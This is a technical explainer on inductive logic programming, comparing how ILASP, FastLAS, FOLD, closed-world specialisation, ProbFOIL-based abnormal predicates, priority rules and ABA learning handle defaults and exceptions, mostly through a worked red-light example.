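ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) compares whole programs, default and exceptions included, and returns one with the best possible score. FOLD instead settles the general part of a rule first, then searches for exceptions without revising the general part. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, by ILASP's developers Law, Russo and Broda (2020), describes the system as a collection of algorithms in which each version fixes a weakness of the one before.

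Aleph and many other older systems learn one rule at a time and set aside the examples it covers. This works for Horn rules because a later rule cannot undo an earlier conclusion, but with negation as failure it can. Suppose a learner has covered the 39 cars that stopped with "vehicles stop unless abnormal", and then adds a rule that makes every vehicle abnormal. The program no longer concludes that any of them stop, but the learner has already set them aside. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021) gives this as the reason most learners of answer set programs consider all the examples at once. FOLD deals with the problem by using the covered cars as counterexamples when it learns the exceptions.

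### Learning from answer sets

In most inductive logic programming an example is a single atom, such as `stops(v1)`. In ILASP an example describes part of an answer set. It lists some atoms that the answer set must contain (the inclusions) and some that it must not contain (the exclusions). Together these form a partial interpretation, "partial" because it can leave other atoms open. Each example can also have a context, a small program that applies to that example only. Two of the 60 road users look like this:

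```
#pos(v1@1,  {stops(v1)}, {}, {vehicle(v1).}).
#pos(v41@1, {}, {stops(v41)}, {vehicle(v41). siren(v41).}).
```

The four slots hold the example's name, its inclusions, its exclusions and its context. The number after `@` is the penalty for leaving the example unexplained. ILASP tests a hypothesis on v41 by combining the hypothesis with the background knowledge and the two facts in v41's context. The resulting program accepts the example if at least one of its answer sets contains all the inclusions and none of the exclusions.

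Both examples above are positive in ILASP's sense, even though v41 did not stop. A positive example requires at least one matching answer set, and a negative example, written `#neg`, requires that no answer set match. If every program we consider has exactly one answer set, we can express v41's behaviour as either a positive example that excludes `stops(v41)` or a negative example that includes it.

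Positive and negative examples differ once a program has several answer sets. Law and colleagues illustrate this with three coins. Given two sets of flips as positive examples, ILASP learns that a coin shows heads unless the program proves it shows tails, and tails unless the program proves it shows heads. These two rules have eight answer sets, one for each way the three coins can land, and each set of flips matches one of them. The first coin, c1, landed on heads both times. If the user adds a negative example to rule out `tails(c1)`, ILASP adds the fact `heads(c1)`, which makes that coin an exception to the general rule.

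Earlier systems usually applied only one kind of test. Brave learners require at least one answer set to fit the examples, and cautious learners require every answer set to fit them. *The Complexity and Generality of Learning Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) compares the programs that each approach can learn. Brave learners, for instance, cannot learn a constraint such as "no coin may show both sides", because their examples never rule out an answer set. ILASP has two kinds of example, which let it apply both tests.

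The brave test can be too easy to pass. ILASP can learn choice rules, such as:

```
0 {stops(X)} 1 :- vehicle(X).
```

This means that a vehicle may or may not stop. If all 60 road users are positive examples, this short rule explains them all, including v40, and scores better than any other rule in this section. But it doesn't predict whether any vehicle will stop. We can prevent ILASP from learning it by giving the road users who did not stop as negative examples, or by not allowing choice rules. We don't allow choice rules in the calculations below.

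A penalty applies to a whole example, not to its individual atoms, so we need a separate example for each of the 60 road users. If we put them all into one example, a single wrong prediction about v40 would leave the entire example unexplained.

### The score

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, define the score of a hypothesis H as

S(H) = |H| + the sum of the penalties of the examples that H does not cover

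where |H| is the length of H, counted in literals. Each head and each condition counts as one. Lower scores are better. With a penalty of 1 for each road user, the main candidates score as follows:

| Hypothesis | Length | Not covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules at all | 0 | the 39 that stopped | 39 |
| Vehicles stop | 2 | v40 and the 8 with sirens | 11 |
| Vehicles stop unless they have a siren on | 3 | v40 | 4 |
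| The same, through an abnormality predicate | 5 | v40 | 6 |
| FOLD's program, which lists v40 by name | 7 | none | 7 |

ILASP returns the third hypothesis:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not siren(X).
```

The condition `not siren(X)` adds one to the length and removes eight penalties. FOLD's program is the only one without errors, but it uses two literals to name v40. Leaving v40 unexplained adds a penalty of only one.

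ILASP also avoids FOIL's rule that "anything that is neither a pedestrian nor sounding a siren stops", which predicts that stray dogs stop at red lights. This rule would also score 4, because it has the same length and the same single error as the rule about vehicles. But ILASP considers only safe rules, in which every variable appears in at least one positive condition, and both conditions of this rule are negative. Extra ambulances could mislead FOLD-R++, but with 13 sirens instead of eight, ILASP would still learn the rule about vehicles, again with a score of 4.

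If the ambulances had never come to the light, the rule "vehicles stop" would score 3, with v40 as its one error. In that case, FOLD's published pseudocode produces a list of 39 names, which would score 39 if written as separate facts.

An example can also have an infinite penalty, which means every solution must cover it. ILASP uses an infinite penalty when the user gives none. If all 60 road users had infinite penalties, ILASP would find no solution using `vehicle`, `pedestrian` and `siren` as conditions, because v40 has the same description as the cars that stopped. FOLD must also cover every example, but it can do so by naming individual road users in its rules. ILASP can do this only if the user allows names in the hypothesis space.

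Finite penalties therefore determine how much error ILASP tolerates. A penalty of 5 has the same effect as five copies of the example, so users can raise the penalties of a rare class to stop ILASP from treating the whole class as noise. High penalties can also cause overfitting. With a penalty of 10 per road user, for example, ILASP would memorise v40 if the hypothesis space allowed rules to name individual road users.

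### When an abnormality predicate is worth its length

Using an abnormality predicate makes the red-light program two literals longer than writing the siren condition directly in the default, because `ab` has to appear once in the default and once as the head of its own rule. The same is true for any exception with a single condition.

Exceptions that need several conditions at once are different. Suppose a vehicle is exempt only if its siren and its flashing lights are both on. A rule can negate each condition separately, but it cannot negate the two as a pair. Without an abnormality predicate, we need two rules:

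```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not siren(X).
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not lights(X).
```

With one, we can write the exception as a person would state it:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)    :- siren(X), lights(X).
```

Both versions have six literals, so they score the same. If the default or the exception has one more condition, the version with the abnormality predicate is shorter, because the direct version repeats the whole default for each part of the exception.

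| Conditions in the default | Conditions in the exception | Direct length | Length with `ab` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

Some exceptions need an extra predicate, regardless of the hypothesis's length. One example is "vehicles stop unless a police officer waves them on". If we write the conditions `officer(Y), not waves_on(Y,X)` directly into the default, the rule applies whenever some officer is not waving the vehicle on. It wrongly implies that the vehicle stops when one officer at the junction waves it on and another does not, and it never applies when no officer is present. A separate rule, `ab(X) :- officer(Y), waves_on(Y,X)`, gives the intended meaning.

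FOLD creates `ab0`, `ab1` and so on by itself. ILASP's users have to plan for such predicates, because ILASP's *Specifying a Learning Task*, a page of the official manual, requires them to specify the space of all rules that the system may learn. They usually do this with mode declarations, which list the permitted heads (`#modeh`) and conditions (`#modeb`):

```
#modeh(stops(var(user))).
#modeh(ab(var(user))).
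#modeb(vehicle(var(user))).
#modeb(siren(var(user))).
#modeb(ab(var(user))).
```

Here `var(user)` stands for a variable that ranges over road users. ILASP adds the negated form of each condition automatically. Without the two lines about `ab`, the hypothesis space would contain no rules that mention `ab`. ILASP learns the definition of `ab` from the examples, so the programmer does not have to supply it. Nested exceptions, such as an exemption that lapses when an ambulance is off duty, would need a second declared predicate if the program is to state them in nested form.

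### How the search works

The first version, ILASP1, translates the learning task into another answer set program, called a meta-level program because its answer sets describe hypotheses instead of road users. An existing solver, Clingo, then looks for the shortest hypothesis that fits all the examples. ILASP1 goes through the hypotheses in order of length. At each length, it finds all those that cover the positive examples but fail on a negative one, and rules them out one by one. ILASP2 works out why such a hypothesis fails and rules out every other hypothesis that fails for the same reason.

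In both versions the meta-level program grows with the number of examples. The next version, ILASP2i, takes advantage of the fact that many examples are alike. It starts with no examples and the empty hypothesis, then repeats two steps:

1. Look for an example that the current hypothesis does not cover, and add it to a set of relevant examples.
2. Find the best hypothesis for the relevant examples alone.

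When step 1 finds nothing, the current hypothesis is a solution for the full data. ILASP2i can be a hundred times faster than ILASP2 on tasks with 500 correctly labelled examples.

This works less well when examples have finite penalties. On the red-light data, ILASP2i might first add v1, a car that stopped. Ignoring v1 adds one point to the score and "vehicles stop" adds two, so the empty hypothesis still has the best (lowest) score. After v2 the two options tie. The rule scores better than ignoring the examples only after ILASP2i adds a third identical car. If a rule is longer or the penalties are smaller relative to its length, ILASP2i needs many more copies of the same example before it learns anything.

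ILASP3 solves this by translating an example into constraints on the hypothesis. To cover v1, for instance, a hypothesis must contain at least one rule that makes a vehicle without a siren stop. ILASP3 then checks which other examples depend on the same constraint. All 39 cars that stopped do, so breaking it costs 39 points instead of one. On the red-light data the search could run like this:

| Round | Best hypothesis so far | Estimated score | Uncovered example found | New constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
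|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no rules | 0 | v1 | some rule makes a vehicle without a siren stop | 39 |
| 2 | vehicles stop | 2 | v41 | no rule makes a vehicle with a siren stop | 8 |
| 3 | vehicles stop unless they have a siren on | 3 | v40 | no rule makes a vehicle without a siren stop | 1 |
| 4 | the same | 4 | none | | |

The constraints from v1 and v40 contradict each other. ILASP3 satisfies the first and violates the second, because that adds a penalty of one point instead of 39. The estimated score can be too low but never too high, since ILASP3 adds a penalty only when it has established that the hypothesis fails on that example. When no unexpected failures remain, the estimate is exact, and no other hypothesis can have a lower score.

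Law calls this method conflict-driven, after solvers that learn why each attempt failed. ILASP4 uses the same cycle with shorter constraints. ILASP3's constraints describe exactly which hypotheses cover an example, and can become very long when programs have many answer sets. ILASP4's constraints give conditions that are necessary for coverage but may not be sufficient. Suppose an example requires `r`, and the available rules include the fact `r`, `r :- t` and `t :- q`. ILASP4 may record only that the hypothesis needs one of the two rules for `r`. If it then tries `r :- t` alone, nothing proves `t`, the example fails again, and ILASP4 has to derive a further constraint. It may therefore need more rounds than ILASP3, but each round is usually faster.

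Law timed the versions on two kinds of task. The first was to learn which graphs are Hamiltonian, meaning that some route visits every node once and returns to its start. In the second, an agent had to learn which moves a grid allows and invent an extra predicate to describe them. ILASP4 has two variants, which differ in how much each constraint records.

| Task | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4, two variants |
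|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian graphs, 200 correct examples | 3 s | 64 s | 5 s and 3 s |
| Hamiltonian graphs, 60 examples, 5% mislabelled | 237 s | 36 s | 9 s and 6 s |
| Hamiltonian graphs, 180 examples, 5% mislabelled | over 30 min | 63 s | 47 s and 44 s |
| Grid moves with an invented predicate, 50 examples | 3 s | 1,092 s | 15 s and 12 s |

The last row also applies to abnormality predicates, since they are invented. The examples give no direct information about an invented predicate, so many answer sets may fit each example, and ILASP3's constraints become extremely long. All versions should be fast on the red-light data. If the hypothesis space contains only rules with direct conditions such as `not siren`, every program has a single answer set, and ILASP3 and ILASP4 then behave almost alike.

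*Efficient lifting of symmetry breaking constraints for complex combinatorial problems* (2022) reports that, even with the shorter constraints, ILASP4's methods performed poorly on hard instances of a configuration problem. The paper introduces a faster way to compute the constraints.

### What the search costs

A two-part theorem in the 2018 paper on noisy examples describes how hard the learning problem is in the worst case, for programs without variables.

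- Checking whether a given hypothesis is a solution is DP-complete. DP problems combine a question in NP with one in co-NP. Here the first is whether every positive example that must be covered has a matching answer set, and the second is whether every such negative example has none.
- Deciding whether a task has any solution is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. This is one level above NP. Even after guessing the right hypothesis, a computer still needs the answers to NP questions in order to check it.

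Both results also hold when every example must be covered, so penalties do not make either problem harder. Checking a hypothesis is easy for stratified programs like the one about red lights, because a computer can evaluate them level by level.

The more common obstacle is the number of possible rules. Every version of ILASP begins by listing all the rules that the mode declarations allow. Each predicate can appear in a rule as a positive condition, as a negated one or not at all, so n predicates give 3ⁿ combinations. Of these, 2ⁿ have no positive condition and are unsafe. With `vehicle`, `pedestrian` and `siren`, that leaves 19 possible rules for `stops`. If we also declare `ab` as a head and a condition, the number rises to 130. With ten predicates and no `ab`, there are 58,025. Allowing rules with several variables increases the number much further.

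Users keep the list short by limiting the number of variables and conditions in a rule. They can also set a limit called recall, described on the manual's *Mode Declarations* page, on how often one declaration can contribute to the same rule. Each limit may exclude the best rule, and ILASP's guarantee applies only to the rules that remain.

### Does the best score give better predictions?

A learner that commits to one explanation of the examples before choosing rules can miss a better program. Law gives an example with XHAIL, a system that first looks for the smallest set of facts that explains the examples and then generalises them into rules. The background knowledge says that `p(X)` holds if `r(X)` does, or if both `q(X,1)` and `q(X,2)` do. The examples require `p(b)`, with a penalty of 100, and rule out `p(a)`, with a penalty of 50. XHAIL explains `p(b)` with the single fact `r(b)`,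 because the alternative needs two facts. It then generalises this fact to a rule that also makes `p(a)` true and scores 51. A general rule for `q` would have applied only to b and scored 1.

Law, Russo and Broda tested whether such differences matter on real data by comparing ILASP3 with Inspire, a faster system based on XHAIL. The task was sentence chunking, which means splitting sentences into short phrases. For example, "Thai opposition party to boycott general election" splits into "Thai opposition party", "to boycott" and "general election". Inspire can miss the best hypothesis because it uses XHAIL's first step, discards rules that seem to apply to few cases, and stops searching after 30 minutes. The F1 scores below are for sentences not used in training.

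| Data set | Inspire, 100 examples | ILASP3, 100 examples | Inspire, 500 examples | ILASP3, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines 1 | 73.1 | 74.2 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Headlines 2 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 77.2 |
| Images 1 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 75.3 | 80.8 |
| Images 2 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Students | 67.0 | 72.5 | 66.3 | 75.6 |

ILASP3 did better than Inspire in all ten comparisons, although the table shows Inspire at its best setting for each. Its average lead was 2.3 points with 100 examples and 6.4 points with 500. Inspire did worse with more data on four of the five data sets. Law and colleagues suggest this happened because Inspire stopped further from the best hypothesis when it had more examples. ILASP3 took two to seven minutes with 100 examples and 15 to 27 minutes with 500.

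Part of the lead may come from how the two systems represented the examples rather than from the search. Inspire grouped the splits of each chunk with an extra rule in the background knowledge, while ILASP3 used one partial interpretation per chunk.

ILASP3 has also been compared with Aleph, which is closer to FOLD because it adds the best single rule at each step. On 60 people's preferences between cars, Aleph predicted 73% of choices correctly and ILASP3 predicted 88%. But ILASP3 learned ranked preferences, such as "prefers hybrids, then automatic sedans", which Aleph cannot express, so the difference in search may not explain the whole gap. Neither experiment included FOLD. On the red-light data, FOLD-R++ uses a greedy search and finds the same exception as ILASP, so ILASP's extra work is not always necessary.

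Law and colleagues point out that the hypothesis with the lowest (best) score should be more likely to be correct if the scoring is reasonable for the task, but another hypothesis may still predict new data better.

### FastLAS

FastLAS, from the same research group, still guarantees an optimal score but does not list every rule. For each example, it finds the rules that could help explain that example, and uses them to build a much smaller set that is certain to contain at least one of the best hypotheses. It then searches only that set.

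In exchange, FastLAS can learn fewer kinds of program. *Scalable Non-observational Predicate Learning in ASP* (Law, Russo and colleagues, 2021) describes the restrictions of the original algorithm. The background knowledge combined with each example's context must have exactly one answer set, and a predicate that FastLAS is learning cannot appear as a condition in any rule. FastLAS can therefore learn "vehicles stop unless they have a siren on" directly, but it cannot learn both a default that uses `ab` and the definition of `ab`. It also cannot learn recursive rules or choice rules.

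An extension called FastNonOPL relaxes some of this. It can learn a predicate that the examples never mention, as long as the background knowledge connects it to something they do mention. We could write the default ourselves:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not ab(X).
```

FastNonOPL could then learn `ab(X) :- siren(X)` from the same 60 observations, with a score of 3. This approach suits cases where the general norm is known and only its exceptions need to be learned. In tests on moves in a grid, FastNonOPL and ILASP2i both averaged 99.5% accuracy, but FastNonOPL was faster and searched a hypothesis space more than a hundred times smaller.

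D'Asaro (2026), in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, works through many small tasks in the current version, which includes both algorithms. In one, an eagle and a sparrow fly, an ostrich does not, and all three have wings. FastLAS learns:

```
flies(V0) :- not flightless(V0), animal(V0).
```

The rule leaves out wings because a shorter rule already fits the examples. FastLAS automatically adds the type `animal(V0)` to make the rule safe. On the red-light data, adding the type automatically would bring back the tie that ILASP avoids, because it would allow the rule "any road user that is neither a pedestrian nor sounding a siren stops". But FastLAS can use a negated condition only if the user declares it, so declaring `not siren` and leaving out `not pedestrian` removes the tie.

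FastLAS still slows down when the user allows too many variables per rule. In one of D'Asaro's tests, a run with a limit of two variables took 0.06 seconds. A run with a limit of five had not finished after two minutes, although the correct rule needed only two variables.

Users of FastLAS can also define their own score. ILASP always adds length and penalties, but FastLAS can give some conditions more weight than others. If a negated condition added 10 to the score instead of 1, "vehicles stop" would still score 11 on the red-light data, while the version with the siren exception would rise from 4 to 13. FastLAS would then leave out the exception, even though eight vehicles support it.

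Another option shows how strongly the data support a prediction. The user describes a new case, and FastLAS finds the best hypothesis that agrees with a given prediction and the best one that does not. For a new vehicle with its siren on, the best hypothesis under which it stops has a score of 11, and the best one under which it does not stop has a score of 4.

D'Asaro also reran an earlier experiment on access control, in which FastLAS learns a policy from a log of granted and refused requests. When FastLAS had to cover every example, it learned about 55 rules, some of which applied to a single user. With a penalty of 1 for each uncovered example, it learned about nine rules, including one that lets managers handle budgets. The F1 score on new requests rose from 0.929 to 0.974.

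These scores are less impressive than they look, because 409 of the 449 requests in the first training set were granted. On data with that mix, a policy that accepted everything would have an F1 score of about 0.95, which is higher than the 55-rule policy's score and close to the nine-rule policy's. The nine-rule policy granted every request it should have, but 5% of the requests it granted should have been refused. If the test data had the same mix, it granted more than half of the requests it should have refused. Because the penalties were equal, getting the few refusals wrong added little to the total penalty. Higher penalties for refusals would make FastLAS give them more weight.

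## What other ways are there to learn exceptions?

Programs could learn exceptions long before FOLD and ILASP existed. One early method took a rule that a person or program had already produced and repaired it when a counterexample turned up, rather than learning a default itself.

### Repairing a rule that is too general

Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton published this method, closed-world specialisation, in 1991. Suppose a program contains the rule `stops(X) :- vehicle(X)`, and we then learn that v40 did not stop. The method repairs the program in three steps.

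1. Find the rule that directly produced the false conclusion.
2. Invent a new predicate and add its negation to that rule.
3. Record v40 as a fact under the new predicate.

If we do this for all nine vehicles that did not stop, the program becomes:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not c1(X).
c1(v40).
c1(v41).
...
c1(v48).
```

Here `c1` is an abnormality predicate under another name. Because it only lists individuals so far, the program still predicts that a new ambulance with its siren on will stop. To generalise the list, we can run a rule learner with the nine facts as positive examples of `c1` and the 39 cars that stopped as negative ones. It finds `c1(X) :- siren(X)`, which replaces every fact except `c1(v40)` and makes the program equivalent to FOLD's. Bain, Muggleton and Ashwin Srinivasan built on the method in 1992 to distinguish exceptions from noise.

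If the ambulances never come to the light, FOLD's published pseudocode loses the default. Closed-world specialisation starts with the default and never deletes it, and in this case it adds one fact, `c1(v40)`.

Bain and Muggleton wanted each repair to be minimal, so that the program gives up the false conclusion and as little else as possible. They argued that classical logic cannot always provide such a repair. Horn rules, for example, cannot express "every vehicle except v40". We would have to delete the rule and write a separate statement for each of the other 47 vehicles, which would leave no prediction for new vehicles. If a program can refer to infinitely many things, such as numbers, no finite list of statements is long enough. The condition `not c1(X)` avoids the problem because anything not listed as an exception counts as normal.

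Wrobel (1993), in *On the proper definition of minimality in specialization and theory revision*, disputes both the device and the goal. Wrobel considers the invented predicate needlessly complex because a set of exceptions attached to the rule, as in "X is a vehicle and X is not in {v40}", has the same effect. The objection is fair when the exceptions are only a list of names, but an invented predicate can also have a rule of its own, such as the one about sirens. If a long list of exceptions fails a plausibility test set by the user, Wrobel's system, KRT, adds conditions to the rule itself.

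Wrobel argues against minimal repairs because they would leave a program with an answer to every question after a correction about just one car. A program that implies "v40 stops" also implies "v40 stops or it is raining" and "v40 stops or it is not raining". Together, these two statements imply that v40 stops, so any repair must remove at least one of them, and a minimal repair removes only one. If we then add the fact that v40 did not stop, the remaining statement implies either that it was raining or that it was not. The same argument works for any other statement.

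Minimal repairs can also leave conclusions without support. Suppose the program has another rule, `waits(X) :- stops(X)`, from which it concluded that v40 waits. This conclusion can't be used to prove that v40 stops, so a minimal repair keeps it, even though the reason for it has gone. Closed-world specialisation removes it, because once the changed rule no longer proves that v40 stops, the program can't prove that v40 waits either. Wrobel uses an equivalent example to show that Bain and Muggleton's algorithm doesn't meet its own standard of minimal repair. In this case, though, a person would prefer the algorithm's result to the minimal repair.

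In Wrobel's alternative, a repaired program may contain only the original statements and more specific versions of them. The repair can change facts as well as rules. The conclusion that v40 stops depends on the rule about vehicles and on the fact that v40 is a vehicle, and either could be wrong. For example, the observer may have mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. Closed-world specialisation always changes the rule, and FOLD and ILASP take the recorded facts as given. Wrobel's method finds every minimal set of changes, and KRT proposes the one that gives up the least confidence.

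Wrobel's repairs are also reversible. If the method withdraws `vehicle(v40)`, it adds the rule "if v40 stops, then v40 is a vehicle". If we later find that v40 did stop, adding that fact restores `vehicle(v40)`. Wrobel concedes that these extra rules are of little interest unless the correction turns out to be wrong.

Learners usually applied closed-world specialisation after learning their rules. Drole and Kononenko instead built it into the learning process of a system that works upwards from individual examples. Inoue and Kudoh had already made exceptions part of a complete learner in 1997. Their method first learns a program that covers the positive examples, then uses negation as failure to add exceptions for the negative ones, as Cerna and Cropper (2023) explain in *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention*. Inoue and Kudoh's programs also have a second kind of negation,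 which means "known to be false" instead of "not provable", so they can distinguish a car that is known not to have stopped from one whose behaviour nobody recorded.

### Turning a probabilistic rule into a certain one

In *Abnormal Predicates*, Khan and Belle (2025) start from a rule that holds only with some probability, such as "birds fly, with probability 0.96". They group the exceptions under an invented predicate so that the rest of the rule becomes certain. For the learning, they use ProbFOIL, an existing version of FOIL that accepts examples with probabilities. If an example has probability 0.8 and a rule predicts it with certainty, 0.8 counts as a correct prediction and 0.2 as a false one.

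ProbFOIL chooses conditions by a measure called the m-estimate:

m-estimate = ( TP + m × P / (P + N) ) / ( TP + FP + m )

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positive predictions, P and N are the numbers of positive and negative examples, and the user sets m. With m = 1, the value on the red-light data is 0.81 for the rule "vehicles stop" and 0.97 for "vehicles without a siren stop".

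Khan and Belle's method has four steps.

1. Run ProbFOIL to learn a rule that names every category of exception, such as `flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X), not ostrich(X), not dodo(X)`.
2. Look among the positive conditions for one that covers all the penguins, ostriches and dodos in the data. Here it is `bird`.
3. Create the predicate `ab_bird` and write a fact for each of those animals, such as `ab_bird(1)` and `ab_bird(4)`.
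4. Run ProbFOIL again on the enlarged data. It now learns `flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab_bird(X)`.

In step 1, ProbFOIL would normally apply a significance test that discourages long rules, because extra conditions often add little. Khan and Belle set the significance threshold to zero so that every category of exception stays in the rule, but this also removes a protection against chance patterns. If v40 happened to be the only taxi at the light, ProbFOIL could add `not taxi(X)` and exempt all taxis because of one driver's behaviour.

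By Khan and Belle's definition, the abnormality predicate covers every counterexample, so `ab_bird` applies to every bird that does not fly, and no counterexample can be treated as noise. On the red-light data, the definition makes v40 abnormal, along with the eight vehicles with sirens. But the procedure collects exceptions from the negated categories, and no category describes v40, so `ab_vehicle` would contain only the eight. The final rule would then be right about 39 of the other 40 vehicles, so it would not hold with certainty. Khan and Belle acknowledge that they assumed complete and correct data.

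Khan and Belle's method may also misclassify new cases. Their outline adds a rule that penguins are abnormal, but the implementation they describe adds only facts about individual animals. With those facts alone, a penguin that was not in the data would count as normal, and the final rule would predict that it flies. The longer rule from step 1 would classify it correctly. FOLD avoids this problem by learning a general definition of its abnormality predicate whenever it can.

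The tests used data that Khan and Belle made up themselves, in sets of 10 to 1,000 points. In each set, 80% were flying birds, 10% were flightless birds and 10% were cats, dogs or rabbits. The second run of ProbFOIL was faster than the first. But the second run depends on the first, so the whole method can still take longer than ordinary learning. When Khan and Belle added invented facts about where the birds came from, plain ProbFOIL took about nine seconds to learn which ones were Australian. The two-stage method took 20 seconds, although its rule was much shorter:

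```
australian(X) :- ab_bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

This rule reuses `ab_bird`, which the program had invented earlier to explain flight. In these data, the English birds were exactly the ones that fly, and for them the two-stage method was faster, taking 3.6 seconds compared with six.

Khan and Belle also found an ambiguous case. If every bird in the data is alive, the penguins are exceptions among both birds and living things, and nothing in the data favors `ab_bird` over `ab_alive`. One dead bird in the data would help. Without one, the choice depends on what people already know about birds.

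Khan and Belle learned of FOLD only while writing their paper, and describe it as very similar in spirit to their own method. They think their method's main advantage is that it treats the rule learner as a black box, so another learner could replace ProbFOIL. It could also attach probabilities to defaults, which neither FOLD nor ILASP does. However, FOLD and ILASP can define an exception by a rule with several conditions, such as "siren and flashing lights", while Khan and Belle's program only collects the members of existing categories.

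### Ranking rules by priority

Khan and Belle cite a 1995 precursor in which Yannis Dimopoulos and Antonis Kakas learned exceptions from patterns in the negative examples. Their method can use any ordinary rule learner, but treats the learned rules as defaults, which may cover some negative examples. It then runs the same learner on those examples to find rules with the opposite conclusion, and gives the new rules priority. If the new rules have exceptions too, the process repeats.

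On the red-light data it might first learn that vehicles stop, and then that vehicles with sirens do not. If some ambulances were off duty and stopped like other traffic, it could add a third rule:

```
r1:  stops(X)  :- vehicle(X).
r2: ¬stops(X)  :- vehicle(X), siren(X).
r3:  stops(X)  :- vehicle(X), siren(X), off_duty(X).
```

The sign `¬` means "it is false that". When two rules disagree, r2 overrides r1 and r3 overrides r2. No rule needs an abnormality condition, and we can add an exception without editing the existing rules.

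These rules also distinguish an exception to a rule from a case outside it, which FOLD's program does not. FOLD's program cannot prove that a pedestrian stops or that an ambulance stops, so both conclusions count as false. With priorities, r2 implies that the ambulance does not stop, while no rule applies to the pedestrian. ILASP's users can get the same result, but they have to declare a separate predicate for "does not stop".

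Dimopoulos and Kakas proved that their method converges to the correct concept in the limit, as the number of examples grows. The proof doesn't specify how many examples are enough, so it doesn't guarantee that rules learned from 60 road users are correct. Like FOLD, the method learns a default before its exceptions.

A simpler ranking puts all the rules in one list and applies the first that fits, as FOLD-RM does. This suits the English past tense, where rules for particular verbs come first, so that "go" becomes "went", and the last rule adds "-ed" to all other verbs. An exception like "went" can be correct even if it shares no feature with any other exception.

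### Learning assumptions and what defeats them

In assumption-based argumentation, a rule may depend on an assumption, which is accepted until an argument defeats it. Each assumption has a contrary, such as "guilty" for the assumption "not guilty". An argument derives a claim from rules, facts and assumptions. If that claim is the contrary of an assumption, the argument attacks any argument that relies on that assumption.

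Since attacks can go in several directions, we need a way to decide which arguments to accept together. A stable extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that, between them, attack every argument outside the set. For the kind of framework these learners use, stable extensions correspond to answer sets.

De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2023), in *ABA Learning via ASP*, use answer set programming to learn such frameworks from examples. In their main illustration, the background knowledge contains the default that defendants are innocent, assuming they are not guilty:

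```
innocent(X) :- defendant(X), not_guilty(X).
```

Mary, David and John are defendants. Alex testified against Mary, and Carol testified against David and John. Alex is a liar. Bob is not a defendant and was away. The positive examples are that Mary and Bob are innocent, and the negative examples are that David and John are innocent. The background knowledge does not yet include a definition of guilt. The learner can add one as follows.

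1. Add whatever facts would make the examples come out right. Here they are that Bob is innocent and that David and John are guilty.
2. Replace the name in a fact with general conditions. Since Carol testified against David, "David is guilty" becomes "anyone whom a witness testifies against is guilty".
3. Check the examples. The new rule makes Mary guilty because of Alex's testimony, so it is too general.
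4. Add a new assumption to the rule, and record Mary and Alex as a case in which the assumption fails.
5. Generalise that case in the same way. Alex is a liar, so the assumption fails whenever the witness is a liar.
6. Delete any facts that the general rules now make unnecessary, such as "John is guilty", and continue until no learned rule mentions an individual.

The result is below. The learner gives its new assumption an arbitrary name, which is changed to `credible` here to make the rules readable.

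```
innocent(X)       :- away(X).
guilty(X)         :- witness_against(X,Y), person(Y), credible(X,Y).
not_credible(X,Y) :- defendant(X), liar(Y).
```

A person is innocent by default unless a witness testifies against them, and the testimony doesn't count if there is evidence that the witness lies. The learner invented a predicate for credible witnesses when a general rule failed. With ILASP, the user would have had to declare that predicate in advance.

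De Angelis and colleagues require cautious reasoning, meaning each positive example must hold in every stable extension. v40 then prevents any set of general rules from fitting all 60 road users. Their learner has no penalties like ILASP's that would let it leave v40 unexplained, so it would have to keep a fact about v40.

*Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (2024) relaxes the requirement to brave reasoning, so one stable extension is enough. A brave learner can fit v40 with general rules, but not in a useful way. For example, it could learn two assumptions about each vehicle, "this one behaves normally" and "this one does not", each of which defeats the other. Every combination of vehicles that stop and vehicles that do not then has a stable extension, including the exact combination in the observer's table. But the rules don't predict whether the next car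 will stop, just like ILASP's choice rule that a vehicle may or may not stop.

FOLD cannot learn rules that defeat each other like this, because its programs are stratified. ILASP can learn them, and it searches for the rules with the best score, while the steps above stop once the rules are general. De Angelis and colleagues left a formal and experimental comparison with other learners to future work.

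### Negating an invented predicate

The combination of an invented predicate and negation as failure can do more than list exceptions. Cerna and Cropper use it to express "all". Their example comes from Zendo, a game in which one player thinks of a secret rule about structures built from coloured pieces. The other players build structures, learn which ones follow the rule, and try to guess it. If the rule is that every cone is red, a learner without negated inventions may need one rule for two red cones, another for three, and so on. Cerna and Cropper's system, NOPI, learns:

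```
f(S)    :- scene(S), not inv1(S).
inv1(S) :- cone(S,P), not red(P).
```

The invented predicate `inv1` means "some cone in this structure is not red". A structure follows the secret rule if it has no such cone. The two lines have the same form as a default with an abnormality predicate, such as "birds fly unless abnormal". In that default, the exceptions are birds that the rule would otherwise get wrong, whereas the secret rule has no exceptions and `inv1` describes the structures that violate it.

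Norms for groups often have this form. We could call a junction orderly if every vehicle without a siren stops there:

```
orderly(J)    :- junction(J), not disorderly(J).
disorderly(J) :- at(J,X), vehicle(X), not siren(X), not stops(X).
```

NOPI extends Popper, a system that generates a program, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to rule out other programs. If a program covers a negative example, it is too general, so Popper can discard every more general program without testing it.

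Negation complicates this. Suppose NOPI tries the following on the red-light data:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not inv1(X).
inv1(X)  :- pedestrian(X).
```

The program is too general, because it predicts that vehicles with sirens stop. If we make the second rule narrower, `inv1` covers fewer road users and `stops` covers more, so the program gets even more general. NOPI can therefore rule out every version with a narrower `inv1`. But it must keep the version that adds `inv1(X) :- siren(X)`, which makes `inv1` more general and the program as a whole more specific.

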